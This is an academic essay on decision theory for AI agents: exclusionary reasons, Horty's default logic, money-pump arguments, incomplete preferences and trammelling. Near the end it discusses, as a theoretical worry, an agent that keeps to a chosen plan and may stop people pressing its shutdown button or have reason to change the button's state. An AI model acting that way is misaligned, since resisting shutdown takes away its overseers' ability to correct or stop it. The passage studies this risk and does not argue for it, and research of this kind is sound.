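Heuer's observation about luck counts against the proposals that excluded reasons have zero weight or stop being reasons. If that were true of the fees, a parent who made the promise would be no luckier to find that the best school was also the cheapest. The proposal that the promise outweighs the fees avoids this problem, but its defenders have to explain why the promise outweighs large personal costs but not a modest consideration outside its scope.

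The philosopher John Horty once defined an excluded reason as one whose priority falls below some threshold, but he later found a counterexample. A captain orders a soldier to do something, a major orders the soldier not to, and a colonel orders the soldier to ignore the major. Horty points out in *Developing Default Logic as a Theory of Reasons* that the captain's order now seems to stand. But if the colonel had excluded the major's order by raising the threshold above it, the captain's order would have been excluded too, because it has even lower priority. The example works well against a general threshold, but less clearly against Perry, who could say that the colonel reduced the weight of the major's order alone.

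Himma's own objection is that ordinary weighing can explain everything exclusionary reasons are meant to explain. He discusses another of Raz's cases, in which Ann must accept or refuse a complicated investment by midnight. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she refuses without deciding whether the investment is good. Raz thinks she has a reason not to act on the merits. Himma replies that we can model her decision equally well as based on the balance of first-order reasons, which presumably include the risk of an expensive mistake.

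This is convincing for Ann but less so for Colin. Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* (2023) separates promises and orders, which people commonly take to create obligations, from devices such as expert advice, which help people judge the reasons they already have. A weather forecast, for example, helps someone decide whether to have a picnic but doesn't make getting wet any worse. Ann's refusal is the second kind of device because it protects her from her own errors, and an expected-utility maximiser could refuse for the same reason. But Colin may have promised to ignore his book even though he knows exactly how much it matters.

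Noam Gur, another critic Himma cites, accepts the concept but doubts that excluding valid reasons completely is reasonable. If the fees would bankrupt the family, few people would want Colin to ignore them. A defender can answer that the promise never covered bankruptcy, but then someone has to work out what other exceptions it has.

The effect on the axioms doesn't depend much on which side of this dispute is right. Colin's ranking of the same three options changes when he makes his promise, whether the promise excludes the fees, outweighs them or disables them. The critics' explanations do make it easier to describe him as a maximiser whose utilities depend on his promises.

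### Horty's default logic

In Horty's logic, reasons support conclusions by default, so other reasons can defeat them. A default theory in its simplest form has a set W of facts, a set D of rules and a priority order <. A rule X → Y means that X counts in favour of Y, and δ < δ′ means that rule δ′ has higher priority than rule δ. The order is partial, so it may leave some pairs of rules unranked.

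A scenario S is a set of rules that the agent might rely on. Relative to S, a rule is

- triggered if the facts, together with the conclusions of the rules in S, imply its premise;
- conflicted if they imply the negation of its conclusion;
- defeated if some triggered rule of higher priority supports a contrary conclusion;
- binding if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

The premises of triggered rules are the agent's reasons. Horty calls a scenario proper if an ideal reasoner could settle on it. These are the scenarios that contain exactly their own binding rules, except those in which a conclusion is supported only by itself, as when the agent believes A only because of the rule A → A.

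Suppose the grant agent has two rules: δ₁, "if the clinic's X-ray machine is broken, fund the clinic", and δ₂, "if the library roof leaks, fund the library". The machine is broken and the roof leaks, but there is money for only one grant. If δ₁ has higher priority (δ₂ < δ₁), the only proper scenario is {δ₁}. Relying on δ₂ alone fails because δ₁ is triggered and defeats it. Relying on neither rule fails because δ₁ is then binding but missing from the scenario. Relying on both contradicts the budget limit.

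An agent's choices can form a cycle, making its preferences intransitive, even though the priority order on its rules can't contain one. Two defaults are enough to express Tversky's threshold rule. One favours the proposal with more local support, and the other, which has higher priority, favours the proposal with the better health score if the scores differ by more than 10. Applying these defaults to P, Q and R in pairs produces the same cycle as before.

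Horty's definition of defeat also doesn't use numbers. One rule of higher priority defeats any number of weaker rules on the other side, so ten minor reasons to fund the library can't outweigh one major reason to fund the clinic. In *The Logic of Reasons*, Nair and Horty (2016) list the accrual of reasons among the problems that Horty's earlier work doesn't cover or treats inadequately. The basic theory has no probabilities either, so Independence and continuity don't apply until someone adds an account of how the rules handle lotteries.

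To represent exclusion, Horty adds the expression Out(δ), which means that rule δ is out of play, and lets only rules that are not out be triggered. In his simplified version of Colin's case, one rule favors the private school because it offers a good education, and another opposes it because of the harm to public education. Neither has priority. A third rule, based on Colin's promise, takes out any rule that doesn't concern his son's welfare. The rule about public education can then no longer be triggered, so in the only proper scenario the boy goes to the private school. Without the promise, the other two rules would have left the choice open.

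Horty's account even lets a low-priority rule exclude a high-priority one. He is willing to accept this for some kinds of evidence but not for the army, where a captain shouldn't be able to cancel a major's order. He tentatively suggests that some rules could include their own protection against exclusion.

Rules can also set the priorities. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) contrasts Horty's fixed priorities, which are the same in every context, with variable priorities, which the agent's reasons determine. For example, a rule could give the clinic priority during a flu outbreak and the library priority at other times. This dependence on circumstances looks like the context-dependence in Colin's case but is easier to reconcile with a single utility function, since an outbreak is an ordinary fact that the description of an outcome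 can include.

If δ₁ and δ₂ are unranked, neither defeats the other. Relying on {δ₁} makes δ₂ conflicted, relying on {δ₂} makes δ₁ conflicted, and both scenarios are proper. Horty considers three ways to respond. The agent can pick one scenario arbitrarily, which he calls sensible but hard to turn into a rule of inference. It can accept whatever some proper scenario supports, in which case it ought to fund the clinic and ought to fund the library, but it can't do both. Or it can accept only what every proper scenario supports, in which case it ought to fund one of them, but there is no fact about which.

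Horty warns that conclusions shared by every scenario are not always safe. Suppose a man's brother tells him that he will inherit half a million dollars from their mother and nothing from their father, while his sister tells him the reverse. Both siblings are usually reliable, and on either account he gets the money. But they contradict each other, so both may be wrong, and he might be unwise to put down a deposit on a yacht. The grant agent doesn't face this danger if its budget really requires it to make one of the two grants.

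An unranked conflict also behaves like a preferential gap. Suppose the agent has another rule that favours the larger of two grants for the same purpose. It will then choose A+, which adds $500 to the library grant, over A. But the extra $500 does not rank δ₁ and δ₂, so the agent may still choose either A+ or B. If we say the agent prefers one option to another only when every proper scenario requires that choice, its preferences are incomplete.

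*Acting for the Right Reasons* (Baum, Dargasz and colleagues, 2024) applies the logic to a delivery robot that may have to choose between rescuing a drowning person and waiting for someone to cross a narrow bridge. If several scenarios are proper, the robot selects one at random. In a review of Horty's book *Reasons as Defaults*, Thomason (2012) doubts that the logic yet has a satisfactory way to choose between plans. An agent that acts only on what all its plans have in common may not have a coherent plan, and one that picks arbitrarily may pass over a better plan.

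## Test whether the agent can be led into a sure loss

A threshold rule like Tversky's can give software a preference cycle, and unranked rules like Horty's can give it preferential gaps. We can use money pumps to find out what an agent loses from either pattern. The coherence argument needs both patterns to lead to losses, but a cycle does so in a much stronger sense than a gap.

### A cycle with a price at each step

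The agent from the earlier penny pump prefers the library (A) to the clinic (B), the clinic to the playground, and the playground to the library. Each option is now a $10,000 grant to the project, and the agent keeps each preference even if the preferred grant is $1,000 smaller. The agent starts with the library grant, and a trader offers it three swaps, each of which cuts the grant by another $500.

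| Offer | The agent gives up | The agent receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Library, $10,000 | Playground, $9,500 |
| 2 | Playground, $9,500 | Clinic, $9,000 |
| 3 | Clinic, $9,000 | Library, $8,500 |

At every step the agent strictly prefers what it receives, so it accepts all three offers. The library ends up with $1,500 less than if the agent had done nothing. The fee could be much smaller. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson assumes only that a strict preference has some margin, so that the agent will pay at least a little for what it prefers.

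This agent treats each offer as if it were the last. An agent that knows about all three offers can instead use backward induction, which means predicting its later choices and taking them into account now. It predicts that if it accepted the second swap, it would also accept the third and end up with $8,500 for the library. It prefers the $9,500 playground to that, so it would turn down the second swap. It therefore accepts the first swap and keeps the playground, which it prefers to its original grant, so by its own preferences it has lost nothing.

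The trader can get around this by changing the offers. In a version from *A Simpler More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, the agent again starts with the library grant. The trader makes the following offers in order and stops as soon as the agent accepts one:

1. Pay $500 and keep the library grant, which is now $9,500.
2. Swap the library grant for the $10,000 clinic grant.
3. Swap the library grant for the $10,000 playground grant.

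If the agent reached the third offer, it would take the playground. At the second offer it is therefore choosing between the clinic and the playground, and it would take the clinic. So at the first offer it is choosing between $9,500 for the library and $10,000 for the clinic, and it pays the $500. It could have kept the full library grant by refusing all three offers, but it knows it wouldn't refuse them all.

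Backward induction usually requires an agent to trust its future rationality even after it has chosen irrationally, which is implausible. In this pump, every choice that backward induction recommends ends the trading, so the agent needs to trust itself only as long as it has made no mistake. An older pump against agents with foresight, in which the trader repeated any offer that the agent rejected, needed the stronger assumption.

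Gustafsson uses a lottery to pump even a cyclic agent that avoids bad paths, meaning any path that could end in an outcome it wouldn't choose from the full list. Such an agent would refuse to pay the $500 in the earlier pump. Suppose instead that a fair draw will decide which of the three projects gets $10,000. After the draw, the trader will offer to replace the winner with the project the agent prefers to it, for a $1,000 fee. The agent can see that it will accept the offer whichever project wins, so it faces an equal chance of each project at $9,000. It will therefore pay $500 now to make the trader go away, which leaves an equal chance of each project at $9,500. Avoiding bad paths doesn't help, because both paths lead to something worse than the original lottery, which the agent could have kept for free.

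### A gap and a loss of $500

Now suppose the agent has no cyclic preferences but has a preferential gap between the library and clinic grants, so it prefers neither, even when one of them is cut by $500. It starts with A, the $10,000 library grant. The trader offers to swap A for B, the clinic grant, and then B for A−, the $9,500 library grant. If the agent accepts both offers, it ends up with $500 less than if it had refused both.

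The agent has no preference between A and B, or between B and A−. Under maximality, the rule that an option may be chosen if no available option is strictly preferred to it, the agent may therefore accept or refuse each swap. Gustafsson calls a pump forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with every step, and non-forcing if rationality permits going along at every step but doesn't require it at some step. This pump is non-forcing, whereas the pumps against the cyclic agent are forcing.

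A non-forcing pump is a poor way to make money. If the agent tosses a coin at each offer, it keeps A half the time, stops at B a quarter of the time and ends up with A− a quarter of the time. If the agent stops at B, the trader has only exchanged one grant for another and earned nothing. But the agent still has a 25% chance of a pointless loss, so a designer would want a better rule than tossing coins.

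### Gustafsson's argument for completeness

Gustafsson does not rest his case on the $500 pump. He thinks that a rational agent would see the danger and refuse the first swap. He uses this caution to build a forcing pump, which needs the gap to survive a cut of $1,000 to the library grant as well. The agent starts with A, and the trading again stops as soon as it accepts an offer:

1. Pay $500 and keep the library grant at $9,500 (A−).
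2. Pay $1,000 and keep the library grant at $9,000 (A−−).
3. Swap the library grant for the $10,000 clinic grant (B).
4. Swap the library grant for a $9,500 clinic grant (B−).

If the agent refuses everything, it keeps A. Under Gustafsson's rule of precaution, it must not move on to a choice that could leave it with something worse than it can have now and couldn't leave it with anything better. At the fourth offer, the agent may take either A or B−, since it has no preference between them. Refusing the third offer therefore risks B−, which is worse than B, and can't lead to anything better than B, so the agent would accept B. The second offer is then a choice between A−− and B, and again the agent may take either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks A−− and can't lead to anything better than A−, so the agent pays $500 at the start.

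The weak point is the rule of precaution. Gustafsson defends it with the case in which the agent swaps A for B and then B for A−. This sequence is irrational because the agent pays for something it could have kept for free. He assumes that an irrational sequence must contain at least one irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are rational. The second choice can't be the mistake, because by then A is gone and the agent doesn't prefer B to A−, so the mistake must be the first choice. He also assumes that whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent will actually do later. On these assumptions, swapping A for B is irrational even if the agent then keeps B, and even if it was certain from the start that it would keep B.

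This conclusion is hard to accept. An agent that swaps the library for the clinic and keeps the clinic has lost nothing by its own preferences. It also seems odd to pay $500 to avoid a later choice that the agent is free to make well. Gustafsson admits that the result may look puzzling and says one could block it by denying that the agent should ignore its past choices.

The pump also requires that if the gap survives a cut to the library grant, it survives some cut to the clinic grant too. Gustafsson says that whatever makes the two hard to compare should work in both directions. This holds for a design like Wang's, where a gap between A and B means that the two reward models rank them in opposite orders. If both models value money smoothly, a small enough cut to either grant won't change those rankings. So an engineer can't expect to avoid the pump by designing a gap that survives cuts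 to only one of the grants.

### From completeness to transitivity

Given completeness, Gustafsson argues that rational preferences are also transitive. His argument has to cover agents that violate transitivity without having a preference cycle. For example, an agent might prefer the library to the clinic, but be indifferent between the clinic and the playground and between the playground and the library. Gustafsson turns these preferences into a cycle with three gambles whose results depend on an uncertain event, such as the coming winter.

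| Gamble | Mild winter | Average winter | Hard winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | Library | Clinic | Playground |
| G2 | Clinic | Playground | Library |
| G3 | Playground | Library | Clinic |

G1 is better than G2 in a mild winter, because the agent prefers the library to the clinic. G2 is better than G3 in a hard winter, and G3 is better than G1 in an average winter. Each pair ties in the other winters. If the agent prefers a gamble that is at least as good as another in every event and better in one, it prefers G1 to G2, G2 to G3 and G3 to G1. The trader can then exploit it with the three-offer pump.

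This method works for any cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict preference. It therefore supports Suzumura consistency, the condition that there are no such cycles, and Gustafsson notes that it does so without relying on completeness. But if the agent has a gap between the playground and the library instead of being indifferent, the gambles no longer form a cycle. Gustafsson needs to establish completeness before full transitivity, because, as his *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* argues, the money-pump argument for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences. So if the argument for completeness fails, his remaining arguments still allow a Suzumura-consistent agent with gaps.

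### The assumptions applied to machines

Gustafsson assumes that the agent knows in advance which offers are coming, and with good reason, since losing to a trader who knows more than you do needn't show that your preferences are irrational. But an AI agent that negotiates contracts or buys supplies often won't know what it will be offered next. Without that foresight, an agent with cyclic preferences still falls for the simple three-swap pump, but one with preference gaps has no reason to pay $500 at the first offer in Gustafsson's pump, because it doesn't know about the later offers that make precaution seem necessary.

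The pumps with a payment at the start also assume that the agent uses backward induction, which means predicting its own later choices and trusting those predictions. A planner can do this if its choices are predictable, but a system that samples its answers at random may be unable to predict its choice at the third offer. This again makes little difference for the cyclic agent, because if it can't predict its own choices, it will usually be vulnerable to simpler pumps. The argument for completeness requires the agent both to use backward induction and to follow the rule of precaution when it can't tell which of two options it would take, and a developer can leave that rule out.

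The assumption that matters most is that the agent ignores its past choices. Under this assumption, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach. He argues that a lost opportunity is a sunk cost, so once the agent has given up A, the fact that it could have had A is no reason to refuse A−.

An engineer can easily build an agent that violates this assumption by giving it a record of the options it has turned down. Whether a deployed system has such a record depends on how people set it up. A program satisfies the assumption if it handles each offer in a fresh session with no access to earlier ones, even if that setup is unwise, but it may violate the assumption if it has a transaction log. Becoming more capable would not in itself make an agent stop consulting its log.

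One could instead keep the assumption and include the agent's history in the description of each outcome. A reply in the online discussion *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects to defining preferences over such large objects, because nobody can know how their actions will affect the whole future or which actions will become available. A record of declined options is much smaller, since it covers only offers the agent has already seen.

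### Thornley's policy

Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose an option that it strictly disprefers to one it has already turned down. In the $500 pump, an agent that swaps A for B has turned down A. If it follows this policy, it then refuses the trader's offer of A− and keeps B, because A− is worse than A. Refusing doesn't go against any of its preferences, since it doesn't prefer A− to B.

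Thornley also shows that, more generally, the policy never makes the agent act against a strict preference if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming and it uses backward induction. Suppose the agent turned down X earlier and now has to choose between Y and Z. The policy forbids Y because Y is worse than X. This would go against a strict preference only if the agent preferred Y to Z. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer X to Z. Both remaining options would be worse than X, and an agent that could foresee this would have taken X.

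The proof needs both transitivity and foresight. The earlier agent prefers the library to the clinic and the clinic to the playground, but has a gap between the library and the playground. If it turns down the library for the playground and is then unexpectedly offered the clinic, the policy forbids the swap because the clinic is worse than the library, even though the agent prefers the clinic to the playground. Surprises can also cause trouble when preferences are transitive. If the agent swaps A for B, and the clinic then closes so that only A− and A−− are left, the policy forbids both. The sensible choice is A−, so the policy needs an exception outside predictable settings.

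A cyclic agent can't protect itself so cheaply. In the three-offer pump, it can avoid the loss only by ending up with the clinic, the playground or the full library grant, and each of these requires it to act against a strict preference:

- To end up with the clinic, it must give up $9,500 for the library, which it prefers.
- To end up with the playground, it must refuse the clinic, which it prefers.
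- To keep the full library grant, it must refuse the playground, which it prefers.

Under Thornley's policy, the cyclic agent would keep the full library grant. Once it has refused the $9,500 library grant, it can't take the clinic, and once it has refused the clinic, it can't take the playground. But it would strictly prefer the playground at the last offer, so it would have to override that preference.

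Gustafsson considers several ways an agent might stick to a plan and thinks none of them answers money-pump arguments. If the agent follows the plan although it prefers to deviate, he says, it acts irrationally at that moment. If it changes its preferences to fit the plan, it escapes exploitation only by giving up the preferences the argument was meant to discredit. The agent might also make itself unable to deviate, which sounds more realistic for software than for people. Gustafsson replies that this adds an option to the original problem. The trader can then attach a cost to that option, and if the cost is high enough, the agent won't take it.

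Thornley's policy is closest to what Gustafsson calls the Conservative Approach, on which an agent follows its plan as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. Gustafsson concedes that this approach would block his argument for completeness if rationality required it. He objects only that it is hard to see why deviating would be irrational. An agent that has given up A for B, and has no preference between B and A−, seems free to take A−.

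This objection may be right about rationality, but it doesn't help predict what AI agents will do. An agent that always keeps B never loses the $500, even if keeping B is only one of its rational options. The coherence argument would apply only if we had some reason to expect capable agents not to follow this policy, and they have a reason to follow it because it avoids pointless losses.

### Dynamic Strong Maximality

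John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that gaps make agents pursue dominated strategies. In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen replies with a rule similar to Thornley's policy and proves results about it for a wide range of decisions. He calls an agent unexploitable if no forcing pump works on it, opportunistic if no non-forcing pump works on it, and invulnerable if it is both. An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain.

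The rule builds on Strong Maximality, from Bradley's (2015) *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent first eliminates every option that is strictly worse than another available option. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and continues in the same way. Suppose it prefers the library to a school grant, is indifferent between the school and the clinic, and has a gap between the library and the clinic. Ordinary maximality allows it to choose either the library or the clinic. Strong Maximality eliminates the school and then the clinic, leaving only the library. When preferences are transitive, the two rules allow the same options.

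Bradley proves that Strong Maximality always leaves at least one option if and only if the agent's preferences are Suzumura consistent. The cyclic agent fails this condition. Strong Maximality would eliminate the library, the clinic and the playground, because the agent ranks each below one of the others.

Petersen adds a kind of memory. His Dynamic Strong Maximality, or DSM, applies to plans, which specify what to do at each later choice. A plan is permissible if it meets two conditions:

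- It satisfies Strong Maximality among the plans available now.
- It was not strictly dominated earlier by another such plan.

The second condition only breaks ties between plans that the agent already finds acceptable, so DSM never requires the agent to act against its preferences.

In the $500 pump, the agent has three plans: keep A, swap to B and stay there, or swap to B and then to A−. At the start, the last plan is worse than keeping A, so only the other two are permissible. If the agent swaps to B and the trader then offers A−, the agent's preferences alone would allow it to take either B or A−. But under DSM, the agent must keep B because the plan that ends with A− was dominated at the start. The agent therefore can't end up with A−.

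DSM also keeps the agent from paying anything in Gustafsson's four-offer pump. At the start, A is better than A− and A−−, and B is better than B−, so the agent refuses to pay $500 or $1,000. At the third offer it may take B or keep A, but if it refuses B, it must also refuse B−.

In general, how the agent fares depends on how it plans. A myopic agent considers each choice on its own. A naive one picks a whole plan, takes the first step and then reconsiders, without asking whether it will later change its mind. A sophisticated one uses backward induction. A resolute one adopts a plan and carries it out even if it later prefers to deviate. Petersen proves the following results for agents with Suzumura-consistent preferences, but gives no formal proof for resolute agents because that result follows directly from how they choose.

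| Type of agent | Rule | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Strong Maximality | Certainty | No pump can force a sure loss, but some may permit one |
| Naive | DSM | Certainty, or uncertainty with plan-independent probabilities | The agent never chooses a dominated plan |
| Sophisticated | Strong Maximality | Certainty | The agent may still choose a dominated plan |
| Sophisticated | DSM | Certainty or uncertainty | The agent never chooses a dominated plan |
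| Resolute | Keep to the best initial plan | Certainty or uncertainty | The agent never carries out a plan that was dominated at the start |

Probabilities are plan-independent when the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. The condition fails if, for example, a donor gives the foundation money only when she predicts that the agent will later spend it on the clinic. A naive agent might then plan to fund the clinic and change its mind after the money arrives. Petersen points out that agents with complete preferences have the same problem when they choose naively. Sophisticated agents avoid it by considering what they would do after receiving the donation.

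Backward induction needs adjustment for agents with gaps, because it gives no prediction when the agent could later choose either of two options. Petersen splits the problem into parts, each of which assumes that the agent will take a particular one of those options. The agent solves every part and picks the best solution. Even with this method, Strong Maximality doesn't guarantee that a sophisticated agent will be opportunistic, whereas DSM does.

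The theorems assume that the agent's preferences stay the same and that there are only finitely many plans. For the results under uncertainty, Petersen also assumes that the agent has a single probability for each event. An agent that doesn't know what kinds of choices lie ahead needs separate treatment. Within these limits, the theorems refute the claim that an agent with gaps must be liable to pursue dominated strategies. In the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth pressed the further issue of whether DSM makes the agent act as if its preferences were complete.

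### Whether exploiters need ever appear

Showing that an agent is exploitable supports a prediction about AI only if there is also reason to think that developers or training will remove the weakness. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) rejects the argument that advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximiser because it will avoid exploitation, although he thinks a weaker version may be worth keeping.

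His first objection is that no money pump supports continuity. Even Gustafsson offers only something close to one. Take the agent that puts keeping the clinic open above any amount of money for the library. It would pay $500 from the library grant to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of the clinic closing, and the same to avoid an even smaller risk. This may be unwise, but it isn't a sure loss, because the clinic might otherwise have closed. Bales doubts that AI will necessarily avoid such payments, or that an adversary could easily profit from them.

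Bales is less critical of the argument for completeness. He mentions Thornley's objection but suspects that the argument works if the aim is to model an AI's behaviour, though he doesn't defend this view in detail. Petersen's results cast doubt on this view, at least for an agent that can remember what it has turned down, because its behaviour can reflect gaps in its preferences without exposing it to a sure loss.

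Bales then accepts that there will be pressure to make AI more capable, but thinks it is probably too weak to make advanced AI fully immune to exploitation. The usual argument for immunity is that people will work hard to make AI capable, the market will favour the most capable systems, and AI will help to improve its successors. On this argument, the resulting pressure should remove exploitable preferences, because they would presumably make a system less capable.

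One reason is that being exploitable does no harm unless someone or something exploits the agent. A would-be exploiter must know about the agent's preferences, want to profit from them and be able to supply the necessary trades. If the agent has cyclic preferences about a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can exploit them. This doesn't affect Gustafsson's claim about rationality, since he sets aside how likely such a situation is. But a developer has little reason to spend money preventing a loss that will never happen.

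Losses can also occur without an exploiter. The grant agent might face the offers in the three-swap pump because different charities happen to apply in that order, each with its own administrative fee. Bales notes that this gives a reason to remove only the weaknesses that ordinary events are likely to expose. A deliberate adversary could look for any weakness, and Bales acknowledges that access to an AI's source code might make this easier. Someone who could test many copies of the same system might also find its cycles by trial and error. Bales may therefore underestimate the pressure on widely used trading agents to remove their weaknesses, though his argument seems right about preferences that hardly ever affect a trade.

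Immunity to money pumps also protects an agent less than it seems to, because, as Bales points out, people usually exploit each other through threats, false information or superior knowledge. An expected-utility maximiser that knows little about the stock market can still lose money to an investor who knows more. Effort spent removing preference cycles might therefore be better spent teaching the agent about finance.

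Coherence has other drawbacks. Finding the option with the highest expected utility can take an impractical amount of computation when an agent describes the world in fine detail. And an AI with cyclic preferences may not want to build a successor without them. If it prefers the playground to the library, a successor with the opposite preference might pay to fund the library instead, and the original AI would see that as paying for something worse.

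Bales also observes that organisations can survive fierce competition despite being exploitable in theory. Company boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce cyclic group preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. Presumably the cycles do little damage, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm. He calls this suggestive rather than decisive. The comparison is also limited because boards rarely vote on thousands of trades an hour, as an AI agent might.

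His weaker conclusion is that exploitation will push advanced AI to act approximately like an agent that can't be exploited, especially in situations the AI meets often or where exploitation is a serious risk. This pressure could plausibly lead an AI to drop cyclic preferences. It gives much less reason to expect complete preferences, because an agent with gaps in its preferences can respond to the same pressure by keeping a record of the options it has turned down.

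## Check whether the agent drifts into maximising

An agent with preferential gaps protects itself by keeping a record of the options it has declined, but that record also limits what it can do next. An observer who saw only that it refused to swap B for A− would conclude that it preferred the clinic (B). Trammelling is the process by which such an agent comes to act as if its preferences were complete. If trammelling goes far enough, capable agents could still end up as maximisers, though not for the reason given in the coherence argument.

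### A committee with vetoes

John Wentworth once defended agents with gaps in their preferences. In *Why Subagents?* (2019), he modelled such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with its own utility function. The committee accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off, so it keeps what it has whenever the members disagree. The committee isn't indifferent in these cases, since an indifferent agent would swap back and forth for free.

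With finitely many options, a committee of this kind can represent any preferences without cycles. The options can be placed in a space where the agent prefers one option to another exactly when it is higher on every axis. Each axis then gives one member's utilities. Wentworth's main example is a financial market. Traders won't accept deals that leave them worse off, so the market never moves from one distribution of wealth to another just because someone suggests it. The market's holdings depend on its trading history, and it has no single utility function even though it is hard to exploit.

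### The contract

Wentworth later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell argue that a committee can do better, by its own original preferences, if its members agree to give up some of their vetoes. Their example is two people choosing a pizza topping, but Wang's two reward models have the same structure. Both models score A at 10,000 library dollars and A+ at 10,500. The first scores B at 11,000 and the second scores it at 9,000. So the second model vetoes any swap from A to B, and the first vetoes any swap from B to A+, although both score A+ above A.

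Suppose the software starts with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time. It is offered B in exchange for A, and then A+ in exchange for B. If both vetoes stay in place, the software never trades. If both lapse, it always ends up with A+, which is worse than the starting position by the first model's ranking. A random contract solves this. Before any offers arrive, it removes the second model's veto for certain and the first model's veto with probability 0.4. The software then always holds B when the second offer comes, and accepts A+ 40% of the time.

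| Arrangement | Ends with A | Ends with B | Ends with A+ | Average value, first model | Average value, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both vetoes | 40% | 60% | 0% | 10,600 | 9,400 |
| No vetoes | 0% | 0% | 100% | 10,500 | 10,500 |
| Random contract | 0% | 60% | 40% | 10,800 | 9,600 |

The contract leaves the chance of B unchanged and turns every chance of A into a chance of A+, so it is an improvement according to both models. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality requires an agent to prefer a gamble that improves on another in this way.

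Wentworth and Lorell generalise the example to any agent that prefers Y to X but has no preference between Z and either of them. They call such preferences strongly incomplete. One can always choose the two probabilities so that Z stays as likely as before and some of X's probability shifts to Y. Once no such trio remains, the options form ranked groups, with ties inside each group, and a utility function can assign each group a number. In the grants example, the draw leaves the software either ranking A+ above B and B above A, or ranking A+ and B equally, both above A. Wentworth and Lorell expect an agent to keep making such changes until it is a utility maximiser. But their utility function ranks only outcomes that are certain, so to maximise expected utility the agent would also have to satisfy the axioms about risk.

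They present the argument as a sketch and list several problems with it. Two members who expect different offers may not find probabilities that suit both, though they might be able to bet on their disagreement. If the value of holding an option changes over time, the members need to agree on a policy instead of a fixed ranking. Bargaining could also break down. Oddly, the members also ignore future offers when they trade but plan for them when they sign the contract.

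### Whether the agent has to be short-sighted

Thornley's reply focuses on this last problem. He says the argument works only against a short-sighted veto rule, which compares each offer with what the agent has now and ignores what might follow. An agent that looks ahead can see that swapping A for B and then B for A+ ends better than keeping A. If it rules out any sequence of trades that it ranks below another available sequence, it never ends up with A, so the contract can't improve the outcome. Petersen gives much the same diagnosis in the discussion under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*.

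Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley proposes that such an agent treat a swap to B as a lottery over what may happen next. If it prefers that lottery to A, it swaps. If it has no preference between the two, he says, neither choice is dominated.

This is right about each choice, but an agent that picks at random can still do badly on average. Suppose the agent has A and can swap it for B, after which it has a half chance of being offered A+ for B. Keeping A is worth 10,000 by both models. Taking B and refusing A+ is worth 11,000 by the first model and 9,000 by the second. Neither plan is worse than the other, but tossing a coin between them is worth an average of 10,500 by the first model and 9,500 by the second. Taking B and accepting A+ if it is offered is worth an average of 10,750 and 9,750, which is better than the coin toss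 by both models. So the agent needs to apply its rule to its coin tosses as well as its plans, and this leaves it less free to pick arbitrarily.

A short-sighted agent won't notice that it missed A+, so it has no reason to change its preferences, but a far-sighted designer or training process might still complete them. Thornley accepts this, but points out that completion doesn't always help. Suppose that half the time an agent with B can later swap it for A+, and half the time an agent with A can later swap it for B+. If the short-sighted agent chooses A with probability p, it misses an improvement with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1−p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. Completing its preferences reduces such mistakes only if the designer expects one kind of opportunity more often than the other. A designer who wants preference gaps for safety could also leave them in.

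### What the agent may choose and what it does choose

Petersen's answer to trammelling relies on Bradley's distinction between the options an agent's preferences permit, those they require and the one it chooses. A hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare hay with water might start walking towards the water. Anyone could then predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that it prefers water to hay. Similarly, an agent that follows Dynamic Strong Maximality picks a whole plan at the start. If it later refuses A− because it gave up A for B, the refusal was part of a plan it picked arbitrarily.

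Wentworth objected that this only "frontloads" the trammelling. From the moment the agent picks a plan, it behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Suppose people press its shutdown button in one plan but not in the other. If the agent happens to pick the second plan, it may then stop anyone from pressing the button, even though it could have picked the first.

Petersen replied that the agent still doesn't choose as if its preferences were complete. Suppose it picks B from A, A+ and B. If it were indifferent between A+ and B, it would have to choose B+ from A+, B and B+, but it may choose A+. A gap between A+ and B fits both choices, and no complete ranking does. He also said that Thornley's shutdown proposal includes further requirements on how the agent chooses, though he hadn't yet worked out how an agent that satisfied both those requirements and his own rule would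 behave.

Petersen seems right that the agent's preferences remain incomplete, but this matters less to someone affected by a single long plan. By the end of the exchange, Wentworth had restated his worry as a question about whether the incompleteness affects the agent's behaviour. He wants an agent that uses no resources to get the button pressed or to keep it unpressed, but still works to improve what happens in either case.

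Another commenter pointed out that a path between incomparable options can force a choice between them. In the contract example, an agent that looks ahead has to swap A for B, even though it has no preference between them, because the swap gives it access to A+. Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B. That is true, but if moving from the library to the clinic represented changing the state of a shutdown button, the agent would have a reason to change it.

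### Options the agent did not foresee

Petersen's reply assumes that the agent has considered every option it might face. If the agent gives no probability to a later offer, it can't have planned for that offer. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* therefore proves separate results for agents that are unaware of some of their future choices.

If an unexpected second choice brings no new options, the agent is not trammelled. Suppose the agent originally saw A, A− and B, took B, and unexpectedly gets to choose again from the same three. It may still take either A or B, and A− was never acceptable.

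Suppose the agent saw only A and B and took B, and someone then offers it A−. It has no preference between A− and B, but it could have had A, so an extended version of Petersen's rule requires it to keep B. Petersen proves that the agent may choose any available option as long as the available options are mutually incomparable and none is worse than any other option the agent has come across.

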